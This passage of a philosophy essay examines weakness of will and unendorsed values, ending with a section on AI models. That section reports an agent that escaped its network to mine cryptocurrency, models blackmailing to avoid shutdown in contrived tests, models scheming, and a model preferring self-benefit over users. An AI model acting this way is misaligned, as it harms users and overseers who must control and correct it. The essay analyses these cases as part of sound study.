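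The explanations of the shocks and of Jane's photograph seem likely to pass such tests, and Augustine's own remarks make the explanation of the pears quite plausible. The explanations of the refrigerator and the crockery are more doubtful. There is nothing to test in the case of Quinn's man, because the only value that could explain his behaviour is turning on radios, which is the behaviour itself. Hobbes said that a man calls good whatever he desires. If "good" means no more than that, the guise of the good can't be false, but it no longer distinguishes ranking an outcome from merely being pulled towards it.

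Nobody has yet documented a case of purely perverse action that every such test would confirm. But the exclusive reading requires such action to be impossible for an intelligent agent, not merely unconfirmed. The attitude version of the guise of the good comes closest to guaranteeing this, but it does so by leaving it unclear what a counterexample would look like.

Suppose the student plays one more video because it will wreck her morning. If she learns that the exam is off, loses interest and goes to sleep, the prospect of a ruined morning was probably what kept her watching. She might have been punishing herself for not revising. If so, she should also lose interest on a night when she has revised well. If she doesn't, a defender of the exclusive reading has to identify some other good that she saw in ruining the morning, and can't just infer one from the fact that she kept watching.

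## Values an agent has but does not endorse

Suppose the student works out that she was punishing herself for not revising. She is dismayed, because she doesn't believe that lazy people deserve to suffer. We might say that a value she doesn't endorse drove her behaviour, which could mean three things.

It could mean merely that some state of hers *caused* what she did. Sripada imagines a father whose son has gone missing in Afghanistan. The father broods so constantly that he gets a headache and takes an aspirin. His love for his son caused him to take the aspirin, but he didn't take it for his son's sake.

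It could also mean that the state *makes sense of* the act by showing what the agent was trying to achieve. The father's wish to be rid of his headache makes sense of his taking an aspirin in a way that his love for his son does not. The exclusive reading is about this kind of explanation, since a ranking that merely causes an action hasn't guided it.

Or it could mean that the act is *attributable* to her, because it reflects what she endorses. An addict who hates his addiction may plan carefully to get the drug. The plan makes sense given his craving, but he will insist that the craving isn't really him. If he is right, the endorsed reading is false of him, because it requires every action to be attributable to the agent in this sense.

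Philosophers usually discuss attributability because they want to know when blame is fair, but these are separate questions. Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, argues that anger and resentment can be justified even when an action reveals nothing significant about the agent's self. If so, the fact that we may blame someone for an action doesn't show that the action came from their values.

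### Frankfurt's three addicts

The best-known account of disowning a motive is in a 1971 essay by Harry Frankfurt, reprinted in *Free Will*, edited by Watson (1982). A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something or not to do it. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. He may want to have the craving but be determined never to act on it.

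Someone has what Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition* when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. The student has one if she wants her desire to sleep to prevail over her desire to scroll. Frankfurt uses the idea to distinguish three addicts who have the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving.

The *unwilling addict* wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he always takes the drug. Frankfurt thinks such a man can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The *willing addict* is delighted with his condition and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. He couldn't stop if he tried, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by his desire for it. The *wanton* has no second-order volitions. He may want both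 to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

The unwilling addict is a counterexample to the endorsed reading, though a defender could exclude him by restricting the claim to actions the agent could have resisted. The wanton is harder to exclude. Frankfurt says that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, but does not care which of his desires he acts on. An agent could therefore be highly intelligent and never act against its strongest desire, yet endorse nothing it did.

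The paperclip maximizer probably isn't a wanton. Bostrom expects such a machine to protect its final goal from change, because a future version that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. It would therefore want to keep acting on its desire for paperclips, much as the willing addict wants to keep his craving. But this prediction is about an agent that plans far ahead for a single goal, and a generally intelligent agent need not be like that.

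Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised the standard objection to Frankfurt. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". The student may want her desire to sleep to determine what she does, but she may also want to be the kind of person who doesn't go to bed when she is supposed to. She could have a third-order desire to act on one of these rather than the other, but one could ask why that desire represents what she really wants, and so on without end.

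Frankfurt had anticipated this. When a person commits himself decisively to one of his desires, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Suppose a man wholeheartedly wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can reply that the question doesn't arise. Watson answers that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. He adds that if decisiveness is what justifies stopping, second-order desires aren't needed, because people can commit themselves decisively to a course of action without them. Watson seems right. When the student decides to go to bed, she is usually thinking about the exam and may not be thinking about her own desires.

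Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires and Beliefs*, object that explaining disowned desires by higher-order desires doesn't readily generalise to disowned beliefs. Someone may catch herself assuming that a man with a strong accent is stupid, and disown the assumption at once. It would be odd if disowning a belief were entirely different from disowning a desire.

Another problem is where second-order volitions come from. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson mentions the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to like their lives. They might well want to be moved by the desires their conditioning gave them. Watson admits that this is a difficulty for his own account as well as Frankfurt's. It would presumably also arise for a language model whose developers had trained it to endorse its guidelines.

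### What an agent values and what moves it

Watson's account starts from a contrast between Hume and Plato. Hume thinks people use reason to work out how to get what they already want. Plato thinks they also use it to judge what is worth wanting, and that these judgements can motivate them. Watson holds that to value something is to think it good, and that this is already one way of wanting it. But people also want things out of appetite and emotion, whether or not they think those things good.

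Sometimes a person sees no value at all in what she wants. Watson imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She sees nothing good in drowning the child, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. Desires like this can also be lasting. A man who believes that his sexual desires are the devil's work thinks he loses nothing by resisting them, whereas someone who has chosen celibacy may think he is giving up something good for something better. More often, Watson says, a person values what she wants but wants it out of proportion to that value, which is the mismatch Mele describes.

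He therefore distinguishes two systems. An agent's *valuational system* consists of whatever considerations, together with her beliefs about the facts, produce her better judgement about what to do. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move her to act. For any situation *s*, let *V*(*s*) be the action that her valuational system recommends and *M*(*s*) the action that her motivational system produces. The claim about intelligent agents then becomes

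*M*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) for every situation *s*.

At midnight, *V* gives "sleep" for the student and *M* gives "scroll". The claim also requires *M* to depend on *V*, since the two could agree by chance. If the videos bored her at half past eleven and she fell asleep, she would be doing what she thought best, but only because she was bored.

Watson argues that an agent's valuational and motivational systems must overlap considerably. If someone were never inclined to act on one of her supposed values, even when the occasion arose, that would be good evidence that she didn't hold it. So an agent with values must act on them some of the time, but it doesn't follow that she always does.

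Watson thinks that only God, as traditionally conceived, meets the full condition. God's judgement is his only source of motivation, so nothing could move him against it. Animals also have a single source of motivation, which is appetite and perhaps passion, but they have no valuational system for it to conflict with. Human beings have more than one source. Watson notes in a footnote that Socrates thought people differed from such a God only in their ignorance and limited power. If Socrates was right, a machine would come closer to God's condition as it became more intelligent and more powerful. On Watson's view, it would also have to lose every source of motivation other than its judgement. Knowing more doesn't obviously remove those sources, since well-informed people still get hungry.

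Upbringing, like appetite and emotion, can motivate people independently of their values. Watson describes someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, who remains averse to it even though she sees no justification for staying married. She may say "divorce is wicked" and feel guilty about leaving. Watson doesn't count her aversion as a value, despite the resemblance, because her own judgement doesn't support it.

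Watson suggests that people's values are the ends and principles they would describe, in a calm moment and without deceiving themselves, as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Sripada objects that a man might calmly go on judging physical pleasure to be sinful because of his puritanical upbringing, even if that judgement didn't reflect what he really valued. The objection has some force, but it assumes that we can tell what the man really values.

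Watson later found a different fault in his account. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), he accepted that a person can be fully behind an action she doesn't judge best. A wedding guest who has to work the next day might dance until four in the morning while thinking it would be better to go home. She loves dancing, has no regrets, and would be puzzled by the suggestion that a desire had overcome her.

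If Watson's later view is right, acting against one's better judgement refutes the endorsed reading only if the agent also disowns the motive. The student at midnight could agree that it would be better to stop and still not disown her motive for continuing. One test is whether she would have been grateful or annoyed if a friend had taken the phone out of her hand.

### Policies about what to count

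Bratman answers Watson's regress without equating endorsing a motive with judging the action best. *Structures of Agency*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that his answer rests on what he calls *self-governing policies*, which are general intentions about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. The student might have a policy that, after eleven, curiosity about the next video doesn't count as a reason for anything. If she then scrolls out of curiosity, she acts on a motive that her own policy excludes.

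Watson would ask why a policy represents her own standpoint any more than a second-order desire does. Bratman answers that plans and policies connect what a person does at different times. If she decides on Monday to revise on Friday, her intention refers to what she will do on Friday, and when Friday comes she revises to carry out Monday's decision. Philosophers who follow John Locke think that such psychological links help make someone the same person over time. Desires can last as long as intentions, but connecting a person's earlier and later actions isn't part of their function.

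Policies can also settle what a person values when their judgements don't. Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young Frenchman who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who can't judge either option better. If he adopts a policy of giving more weight to the needs of the Free French, he values those needs more, whether or not they matter more.

Jenny, the injured athlete, seems to have policies of this kind. She thinks it would be best to retire, but she doesn't count pain as a reason to miss training, and she has organised her life accordingly. On Bratman's account, she may therefore endorse her training, which would make her a weaker counterexample to the endorsed reading than she first appeared.

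But a policy probably doesn't always settle where someone stands. The review mentions that people can form intentions against their better judgment and feel alienated from what they then do. A policy is a kind of intention, so Jenny might feel the same way about hers. The reviewer also discusses a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children matters more than that of her own child, yet has a policy of giving her own child's welfare more weight. Bratman wants to allow that this policy can be rational, but the reviewer can't see how it could be, given what she believes. The reviewer suggests that valuing, self-control and reflection may depend on several structures in the mind rather than a single one. That seems to me a plausible explanation of these cases, and it would make the unity that the endorsed reading requires even less likely.

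*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) distinguishes governing oneself from merely managing oneself. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He managed himself, but he wasn't governing himself while they sang. Similarly, if the student gives her phone to her flatmate at dinner, she will get to sleep on time. But at eleven she may still want the phone more than sleep, and only her flatmate's refusal to return it keeps her behaviour in line with her values.

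In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman attributes reflection on motives, planning and a sense of oneself as lasting over time to "adult humans in a broadly modern world", but he doesn't claim that every agent has these capacities. An agent without lasting policies could still be good at solving problems, but it would have no standpoint, in Bratman's sense, from which to endorse or disown anything.

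### Huckleberry Finn

Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman all look for an agent's real commitments in something like her considered view of her motives or options. *Huckleberry Finn* suggests that those commitments may lie elsewhere. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is stealing, and his conscience torments him until he decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. Two armed men looking for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck says the man is white, then keeps them away by tricking them into believing there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

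Jonathan Bennett's "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) treats this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which all of Huck's principles favour turning Jim in but his sympathy prevails. Nomy Arpaly thinks this gives Huck too little credit. On the raft he has talked with Jim, heard his hopes and fears, and come to see him as a person much like himself. Huck never puts this into words, but in her view his reluctance is a response to the fact that Jim is a person, which is an excellent reason not to hand him over.

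On Watson's 1975 account, Huck's lie oddly comes from outside his values, as a kleptomaniac's theft does, because his valuational system recommends turning Jim in and his motivational system produces the lie. Frankfurt's account seems to give the same result, if Huck wants his conscience to win. But the lie is too skilful and quick to look like an alien impulse, and the smallpox story shows that Huck is adjusting what he does to keep Jim safe. Something in him ranks Jim's freedom above Jim's capture and selects his words accordingly, so it passes the tests for an internal value. This is the clearest case so far of a value that an agent has but doesn't endorse.

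Arpaly also argues that acting against one's better judgement can be more rational than following it. She describes Emily, who has long believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she feels restless and sad. She has noticed that the research makes little use of her talents and that the students who thrive there are very unlike her, but she leaves all this out when she deliberates about her career. One day she quits on impulse and feels relieved, though she calls herself lazy and irrational.

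If Emily's feelings are responding to good reasons that she missed when deliberating, she is more rational in leaving than she would have been in staying. Feelings can also be wrong, and another person might leave a career that suits them because they feel restless. But Arpaly needs only some cases like Emily's to undermine the idea that *M* must come to match *V* as an agent becomes more rational. An agent whose deliberation is faulty may do better if something else sometimes moves it.

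### Caring without endorsing

Sripada builds a general theory on cases like Huck's. As McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, summarises it, people are responsible for actions that something they care about motivates, and not for actions that only other desires motivate. A person's *deep self*, in Sripada's sense, consists of what she cares about, and caring has four marks:

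- She wants the thing for its own sake.
- She wants to go on caring about it, and would feel some loss if a pill erased the care.
- She tends to judge that the thing is good.
- Her emotions follow its fortunes, so that she is anxious when it is under threat and glad when it does well.

A person who has these dispositions towards something cares about it, whatever she thinks about herself. Huck can therefore care about Jim while believing that he shouldn't. An action expresses a care only if the care also influences the process leading to the action strongly enough in its favour. This is why the father's aspirin doesn't express his love for his son.

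Sripada thinks that people's cares often conflict, and that an action expresses the self if even one of them supports it. A woman may love her husband and also be vain enough to flirt with a colleague, and both cares are hers. A dieter who gives in to cake may be expressing a self-indulgence that is as much a part of her as her concern for her health. On this view, akratic actions usually do come from the agent's values, so the exclusive reading could be true even if weakness of will is common. The endorsed reading would still fail, because the agent's values don't form one system and she doesn't endorse all of them.

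The unwilling addict is a problem for the theory. He presumably cares about pleasure, and the drug gives him pleasure, so taking it would seem to express his self. Sripada replies that the addict ranks his health and relationships far above that sort of pleasure. But the dieter may also rank her health far above cake, and in her case a minor care was enough for the action to express her self. McConnell raises a similar objection about real addiction, arguing that Sripada's account makes people who are struggling to recover morally responsible for their relapses, which he finds counterintuitive.

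This objection seems fair if it is about blame, but it is weaker if the question is only whether the person acted on a value. Someone who relapses because he misses his friends is acting on something he cares about, even if nobody should blame him for it.

### Whose values the observer sees

In three studies, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The observers' own moral values also influenced what they took the other person's true self to be. Most readers feel sure that Huck's lie shows the real Huck, and these findings are a reason to be careful with that feeling.

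The pattern also appears when a person's feelings and beliefs conflict. Participants were told about a man who was attracted to other men but believed that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals were more likely to say the attraction was part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to say the belief was. Neither group consistently favoured either feelings or beliefs.

Lee and Feldman repeated the first two studies in 2025 and again found that people saw morally positive changes in someone as more reflective of the true self than negative ones. *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, gives the effect size when people had to choose between fixed answers. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers associated with whether a change was good or bad once other measured factors are set aside, was 0.39 in the original study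 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.51) and 0.20 in the replication (0.16 to 0.23). The effect is real, but it may be about half as large as first estimated.

In a reversed version of Huck's case, he has concluded that slavery is wrong and resolved to protect Jim, but when the men stop him, an old loyalty to his neighbours makes him give Jim up. His judgement and motive conflict as they do in the original, yet the experiments suggest that fewer readers would call the betrayal an expression of his true self. Observers' own values influence their view of what somebody else values deep down, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about normative assumptions. The same bias may explain why we feel that the man with the puritanical upbringing is "really" on the side of pleasure.

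This makes intuitions about the "real" person poor evidence for attributability, though it doesn't show that attributability is an illusion. It is safer to ask whether a state ranked an outcome and guided the action, because we can test this by changing the outcome or the means and seeing what the agent does.

### A craving, an urge, a tic and a habit

Endorsement can also be tested, up to a point. Watson observes that if leaving a desire unsatisfied is unpleasant, a person has some reason to satisfy it. But this is only a reason to be rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower might work just as well. One test is therefore to offer someone a harmless pill that would permanently remove the motive. The unwilling addict would gladly take it, the willing addict would refuse it, and the wanton wouldn't mind either way. The choice shows whether someone wants to keep a motive. Finding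 out whether the motive is a value still requires checking whether it responds to changes in the outcome and the means.

The unwilling addict's craving usually responds to what he knows. He will cross town if his dealer is away, and he won't pay for a drug he knows is fake. He ranks having the drug above not having it and wishes he didn't, so "unendorsed value" describes his craving well. If the mere sight of a syringe made him pick it up even when he knew it was empty, "no value" would better describe that movement.

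In Watson's example, a mother has an *intrusive urge* to drown her child, but she sees nothing good in doing so and does nothing towards it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder are often horrified by such urges and try to prevent them from coming true. A mother might lock away the kitchen knives every night and then check the lock ten times. She checks the lock to keep her child safe, a goal she fully endorses, but she doesn't endorse the tenth check because she knows it makes the child no safer. Relief from anxiety may explain that check better than safety does.

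Many people with Tourette syndrome feel an uncomfortable urge before a tic, can hold the tic back for a while, and feel relief when they let it happen. Although a tic may be no more of an action than a sneeze, someone who blinks hard to relieve such an urge values the relief. She doesn't value the blink itself and would happily do without it if a pill removed the urge.

A *habit* may or may not express something the agent values. Ward's driver, who sets off for a party and finds herself on the road to work, isn't acting on any preference for being at work. Sripada describes a woman who once happened to smile at a stranger, was pleased when he beamed back, and gradually came to smile at everyone she met. He counts her smiling as an expression of her concern for other people's happiness, even when she doesn't notice she is doing it. That seems right as long as the concern still sustains the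 habit. If she stopped caring about strangers but kept smiling at them, her old concern would explain how the habit began, but she would no longer be acting on it.

The table shows how the four accounts apply to these cases and to Huck, assuming that the agents have the second-order volitions and policies one would expect.

| Case | Frankfurt: does the agent want this motive to win? | Watson in 1975: does the agent judge the act best? | Bratman: do the agent's policies give the motive weight? | Sripada: does a care support the act? | Best description |
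|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unwilling addict crosses town for the drug | No | No | No | Perhaps, but he ranks other cares far higher | Unendorsed value |
| Huck lies to protect Jim | No | No | No | Yes, he cares about Jim | Unendorsed value |
| A mother has an urge to drown her child but does nothing | No | No | No | No | No value, and no action |
| A mother locks the knives away | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, she cares about her child | Endorsed value |
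| Someone blinks to relieve an urge | She may want relief, but not the urge | Perhaps, if holding back is worse | Only as a way to get relief | Perhaps, if she cares about being comfortable | Relief is the value, and the blink has none |
| An eyelid twitches without warning | No motive to assess | No act to assess | No motive to assess | No | No value, and no action |
| A driver bound for a party heads to work | No | No | No | No | No value |
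| A woman smiles at strangers out of habit | She may never have considered it | She may never have considered it | She may have no policy | Yes, while her concern for them sustains the habit | A value she has neither endorsed nor disowned |

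## AI systems that act against their own conclusions

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026, calculated during its training that a triangle had an area of 24 square centimetres but kept writing 48. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reproduces part of its reasoning, in which it writes 48, checks the calculation, gets 24 and writes 48 again. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later suggests that a demon has possessed it. Its final answer derives 24 in one line and gives the area as 48 in the next.

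### Answer thrashing

Anthropic calls this *answer thrashing*, and often saw it on problems where the answer key for training was wrong. The triangle's area was 24, but training had mistakenly rewarded the model more for answering 48. Researchers traced the model's "48" to a *feature*, a pattern of activity inside the network, that makes the model more likely to write that number. The feature was already active while the model processed the problem statement, before any calculation. A second tool, which translates internal activity into words, produced a description of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

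The model wrote the correct result on the line above its final answer, so a change of mind doesn't explain that answer. The model resembles Sam, who drinks while saying it would be best to abstain. But compulsion is a closer comparison than akrasia, because Sam drinks calmly and could stop, whereas the model repeatedly tried to stop writing 48. It wrote 24 several times before returning to 48, much as someone with Tourette syndrome can hold back a tic for a while.

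It is harder to say whether any value favoured 48. A defender of the exclusive reading could argue that the model learned to value that answer from the mistaken reward. But the reward was the developers' standard, and it may have left only a link between this problem and this number, like the stimulus–response habits that some psychologists attribute to rats. An outcome-devaluation test would help to decide between these explanations. If the model still wrote 48 after learning that this answer no longer earned a reward, it would be hard to find an outcome that it ranked highly.

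Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, was published in April. It estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, but occasionally it gave up and submitted something like an empty list. Thrashing also affected variable names in code, so wrong answer keys can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic now suspects that memorised sequences of text are the more general cause. That makes it less likely that the model valued the wrong answer, because it can continue a memorised sequence without anything in it ranking the next word as better.

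Anthropic did not see such episodes in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and it analysed the "say 48" feature in only one transcript. The case is still unusually informative because the evidence of a second influence comes from inside the network as well as from the model's complaints. The complaints alone would be weak evidence, since a language model has read many people's descriptions of being unable to help themselves. When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 about thrashing, one instance described it as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". This describes compulsion well, but the instance was commenting on the phenomenon rather than recalling an experience of it.

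Another episode with Mythos Preview looks more like the student's night with her phone. Anthropic asked the model to prove an inequality that it could not prove as stated. The model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified and later said it was giving up, but it kept trying. Then it settled on proving only a trivial case, went over that approach 56 times and confidently presented an incorrect proof. If the model had concluded that it would be best to stop, carrying on would resemble akrasia. But "I give up" may not have meant that, and the model's changing tactics suggest that it was still trying to find the proof it had been told to find.

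### Calculating one move and making another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler conflict. They asked models from Gemma2, a family of small and medium-sized Google models, to earn as much as possible in 50 presses of buttons whose average payouts were unknown. A good strategy includes occasionally trying a neglected button in case it pays better than the current favourite. One standard method scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. A button that paid 0.4 on its only press can therefore score higher than one that has averaged 0.5 over ten presses.

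The researchers told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% in the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this a *knowing–doing gap*.

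This may not be akrasia, even though the model chooses the familiar payout over the option its calculation favours. The calculation shows the result of a prescribed method, which may differ from the model's own judgment about what to do. A clerk can correctly fill in a form that favours one supplier and order from another because he has never trusted the form. The model also came close to the best strategy when the researchers had it try every button at the start. So it does respond to payouts and still ranks its options, though poorly. Its main fault seems to be that it gives too little weight to finding out more.

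The smallest Gemma2 model, with 2 billion parameters, is a better candidate for action without an internal value system. When the history in its prompt showed the same button chosen many times, it chose that button 96% of the time, even if the button gave poor rewards. The largest model did so 14% of the time. This copying resembles a stimulus–response habit, and the researchers think it is left over from training on text, where repetition is a good guide to what comes next.

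In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the beliefs and values themselves. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move around a small maze, where it had to collect a key and open a door to reach a goal. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. To estimate where the model believed it was, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from its moves how much it valued each position.

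The *belief–action gap* is the expected value of the best available move minus the expected value of the move the model made, both calculated from the probe's estimates. Suppose the probe gives a 75% chance that the model believes it is in one square and a 25% chance that it believes it is in another. Moving up is worth 2 from the first square and 0 from the second, while moving right is worth 1 from either. Moving up has an expected value of 1.5 and moving right has 1, so a model that moves right has a gap of 0.5.

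The researchers compared the move that the model made after reasoning with one that they forced it to make beforehand.

| Measurement | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief–action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Average gap in states that the probes had not seen in training | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Share of held-out moves that the inferred values predicted | 29.2% | 45.2% |
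| Share of held-out cases in which the probe found the exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |

The fall in the gap suggests that reasoning brings the model's moves closer to its values, as deliberation is supposed to do for people. The other rows make this much less certain. Random guessing among four possible moves would be right about 25% of the time, so the values inferred for the early moves predict hardly anything. The probe also located the model less accurately after the model had reasoned. A large gap could therefore mean that the model acted against its values, or that the researchers had estimated its values or beliefs badly. Okcu and colleagues say that their method recovers inferred preferences, not the model's true value function. These as-if values can't establish a conflict with whatever actually guides the model.

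In three more direct examples of failure, the model walked into a wall, although it correctly answered that this direction was blocked when the researchers asked in a separate run. The information was therefore available to the model, but it may not have used it when choosing its move. A person makes the same kind of mistake when they absent-mindedly push a door they know is locked. Nothing suggests that the model thought another move was better while it made this one, so plain error fits these cases better than akrasia.

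The researchers also interrupted the reasoning to see which move the model favoured, then added a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases. Such a model is highly suggestible, but suggestibility usually changes an agent's judgement rather than making it act against that judgement.

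### Giving in to a leading question

The same distinction is a problem for the one test presented as a measure of akrasia in language models. In *The Seeds of Scheming*, Yang (2025) proposed an "Akrasia Benchmark" of 132 questions with settled answers, such as what the capital of France is. If a model answers correctly, it gets the question again in other words, again after about 250 tokens of filler, and again with a temptation to answer differently. The temptation might be a remark that many people say London, a decoy in a multiple-choice list, or the question "It's not Paris, is it?"

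Yang tested three models with four ways of generating answers and measured how often each model repeated an answer it had first got right.

| Model | Reworded question | After filler text | Under temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100% | 98–100% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99% | 83–88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 94–96% |

The first two conditions are useful controls because rewording or distraction alone rarely changed an answer. Temptation had a real but mostly small effect. In further tests, larger models tended to resist the appeal to popular opinion better, but size had a mixed effect on resistance to the other temptations. Yang calls the benchmark too easy and its method simplistic.

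A model that answers "London" under pressure has acted akratically only if, while answering, it still judges "Paris" to be the better answer. The benchmark doesn't establish this. The model may have changed its mind, as in Levy's judgement shift, or made an error because it misread a confusing question. Or it may have judged that agreeing with the user was best, in which case it misled somebody but did what it thought best. Yang also describes akrasia as an "involuntary" lapse, whereas on Davidson's definition the akratic agent acts intentionally and believes she could do otherwise.

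Yang's second argument is based on a striking mismatch between models' answers and their behaviour. All 11 leading models that Yang asked answered that scheming, or secretly pursuing an agenda of one's own, was not the best course of action, yet four of them had behaved in ways consistent with scheming in earlier tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research. But a model could reject scheming in general and still judge it best in a particular situation, just as someone can think that lying is a bad policy and still judge, all things considered, that she should lie to the murderer at the door.

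### What models say they prefer

If a model's reports don't match its choices, one might look for a value that it has but does not endorse. The non-profit Eleos AI Research looked for such mismatches in two intermediate versions of Mythos Preview, using 259 interviews and a set of automated tests. According to Anthropic's summary, the model was largely consistent in saying which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks these reports only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, yet did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

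A person can also sincerely say that he prefers long novels but spend every evening on crosswords. That might be weakness of will, but he might also be wrong about himself or be describing the person he would like to be. Nothing in the summary indicates that the model judged the creative task better when it picked the simple one, so a poor self-description is the more likely explanation.

Another of Eleos's results is better evidence that the model has a preference of its own. Mythos Preview wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when told to. When Eleos told it that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks but not other mundane ones. The instruction had been supplying the motive, and without it the model showed a reluctance that hadn't come from the user.

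Mythos Preview's endorsement of its own values is more uniform. Anthropic showed it the constitution, a document describing the character and values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and asked whether the model endorsed it. In all 25 samples, the model answered yes in its first sentence and also raised the problem that it was using values shaped by such a document to judge this one. Opus 4.6 raised this problem in 13 of 25 responses. On another occasion, Mythos Preview remarked that its own endorsement was worthless if any model would endorse whatever specification it had been trained on.

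Watson found this difficulty with the citizens of *Brave New World*. The 25 answers show that the model reliably approves of its values when asked, but the endorsed reading also requires those values to produce everything it does, and they obviously don't produce thrashing. The endorsement isn't empty, though, because training hasn't simply taught the model to approve of everything in the document. It criticised particular provisions and was most uncomfortable with those about deferring to human oversight.

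In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found more support for the idea that AI systems have unified values. They asked many language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The larger models chose more consistently, with fewer circular preferences, and a single utility function fitted their choices better. The researchers could also predict these utilities from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the utilities are more than as-if values.

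One objection is that a forced choice can create the appearance of a preference. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album will still name one if she has to. The framing of the question also affects the answer. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between a change that would benefit the model and saving a user several hours, it chose the change 59% of the time under a neutral framing and 83% when the question came from a "model welfare team". Within a given framing, it was fairly stable, disagreeing with its own majority answer only 8% of the time across 30 rephrasings and reorderings. So the consistency that *Utility Engineering* reports is probably real, but it may hold only for a particular kind of question. Eleos's results are another reason for caution, because a model can rank descriptions of tasks very consistently and then choose different tasks.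 Consistent rankings also need not reflect the model's own values, since a biographer of Napoleon could consistently rank outcomes as Napoleon would.

### Goals that nobody assigned

Some of a model's goals may come from neither its user nor its designers. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term *implicit agency* for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, and traces it to two stages of training. A model first learns to predict human writing, much of which expresses people's goals, so it learns to imitate the pursuit of goals, good and bad. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for acting coherently to get results. LawZero suggests that models resist shutdown partly because the people they imitate don't want to die.

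LawZero's most vivid example comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose researchers reported in December 2025 that one of their AI agents had opened a connection out of the company's network and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's security staff noticed before the researchers did. LawZero also cites experiments in which models from several companies, given control of a fictional firm's email, used blackmail when threatened with shutdown. These scenarios were contrived, and Claude stopped blackmailing when the experimenters told it to put ethical principles first. LawZero is developing an AI meant to have no goals, so it stands to benefit if its diagnosis is accepted.

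Even if the diagnosis is right, it doesn't refute the exclusive reading. A goal that a model absorbed from novels and forum posts can rank outcomes and guide action as well as one that an engineer wrote down, just as people can act on values from an upbringing they didn't choose. LawZero's examples undermine the assumption that knowing what the designers wanted tells us what the system values, but they don't show a model acting against its own judgement. An agent that mines cryptocurrency might be acquiring resources for some purpose, or it might be continuing a familiar pattern of commands with no purpose. Testing whether it stopped once the coins were worthless could help distinguish these explanations.

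### Whether greater capability removes the conflict

Omohundro (2008) gave a reason to expect that these conflicts won't last. An agent with circular preferences wastes resources by its own standards, as the trader with the money pump does. If it can examine and modify itself, it has a reason to find the inconsistency and remove it. A self-improving machine could repair faults before they did any harm, whereas evolution corrects only faults that have already harmed our ancestors. On this argument, human weakness of will is a defect that a sufficiently capable AI would remove from itself.

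The argument assumes that the agent can detect the conflict, that it can change whatever causes it, and that the part making the repair uses the right standard. In answer thrashing, the first assumption held but the second failed, because the model repeatedly detected its mistake but couldn't change the memorised sequence behind it. Developers can retrain a model, and a future system might be able to retrain itself. Until then, an AI in the middle of a task may be no better able to correct itself than a person who knows that she bites her nails.

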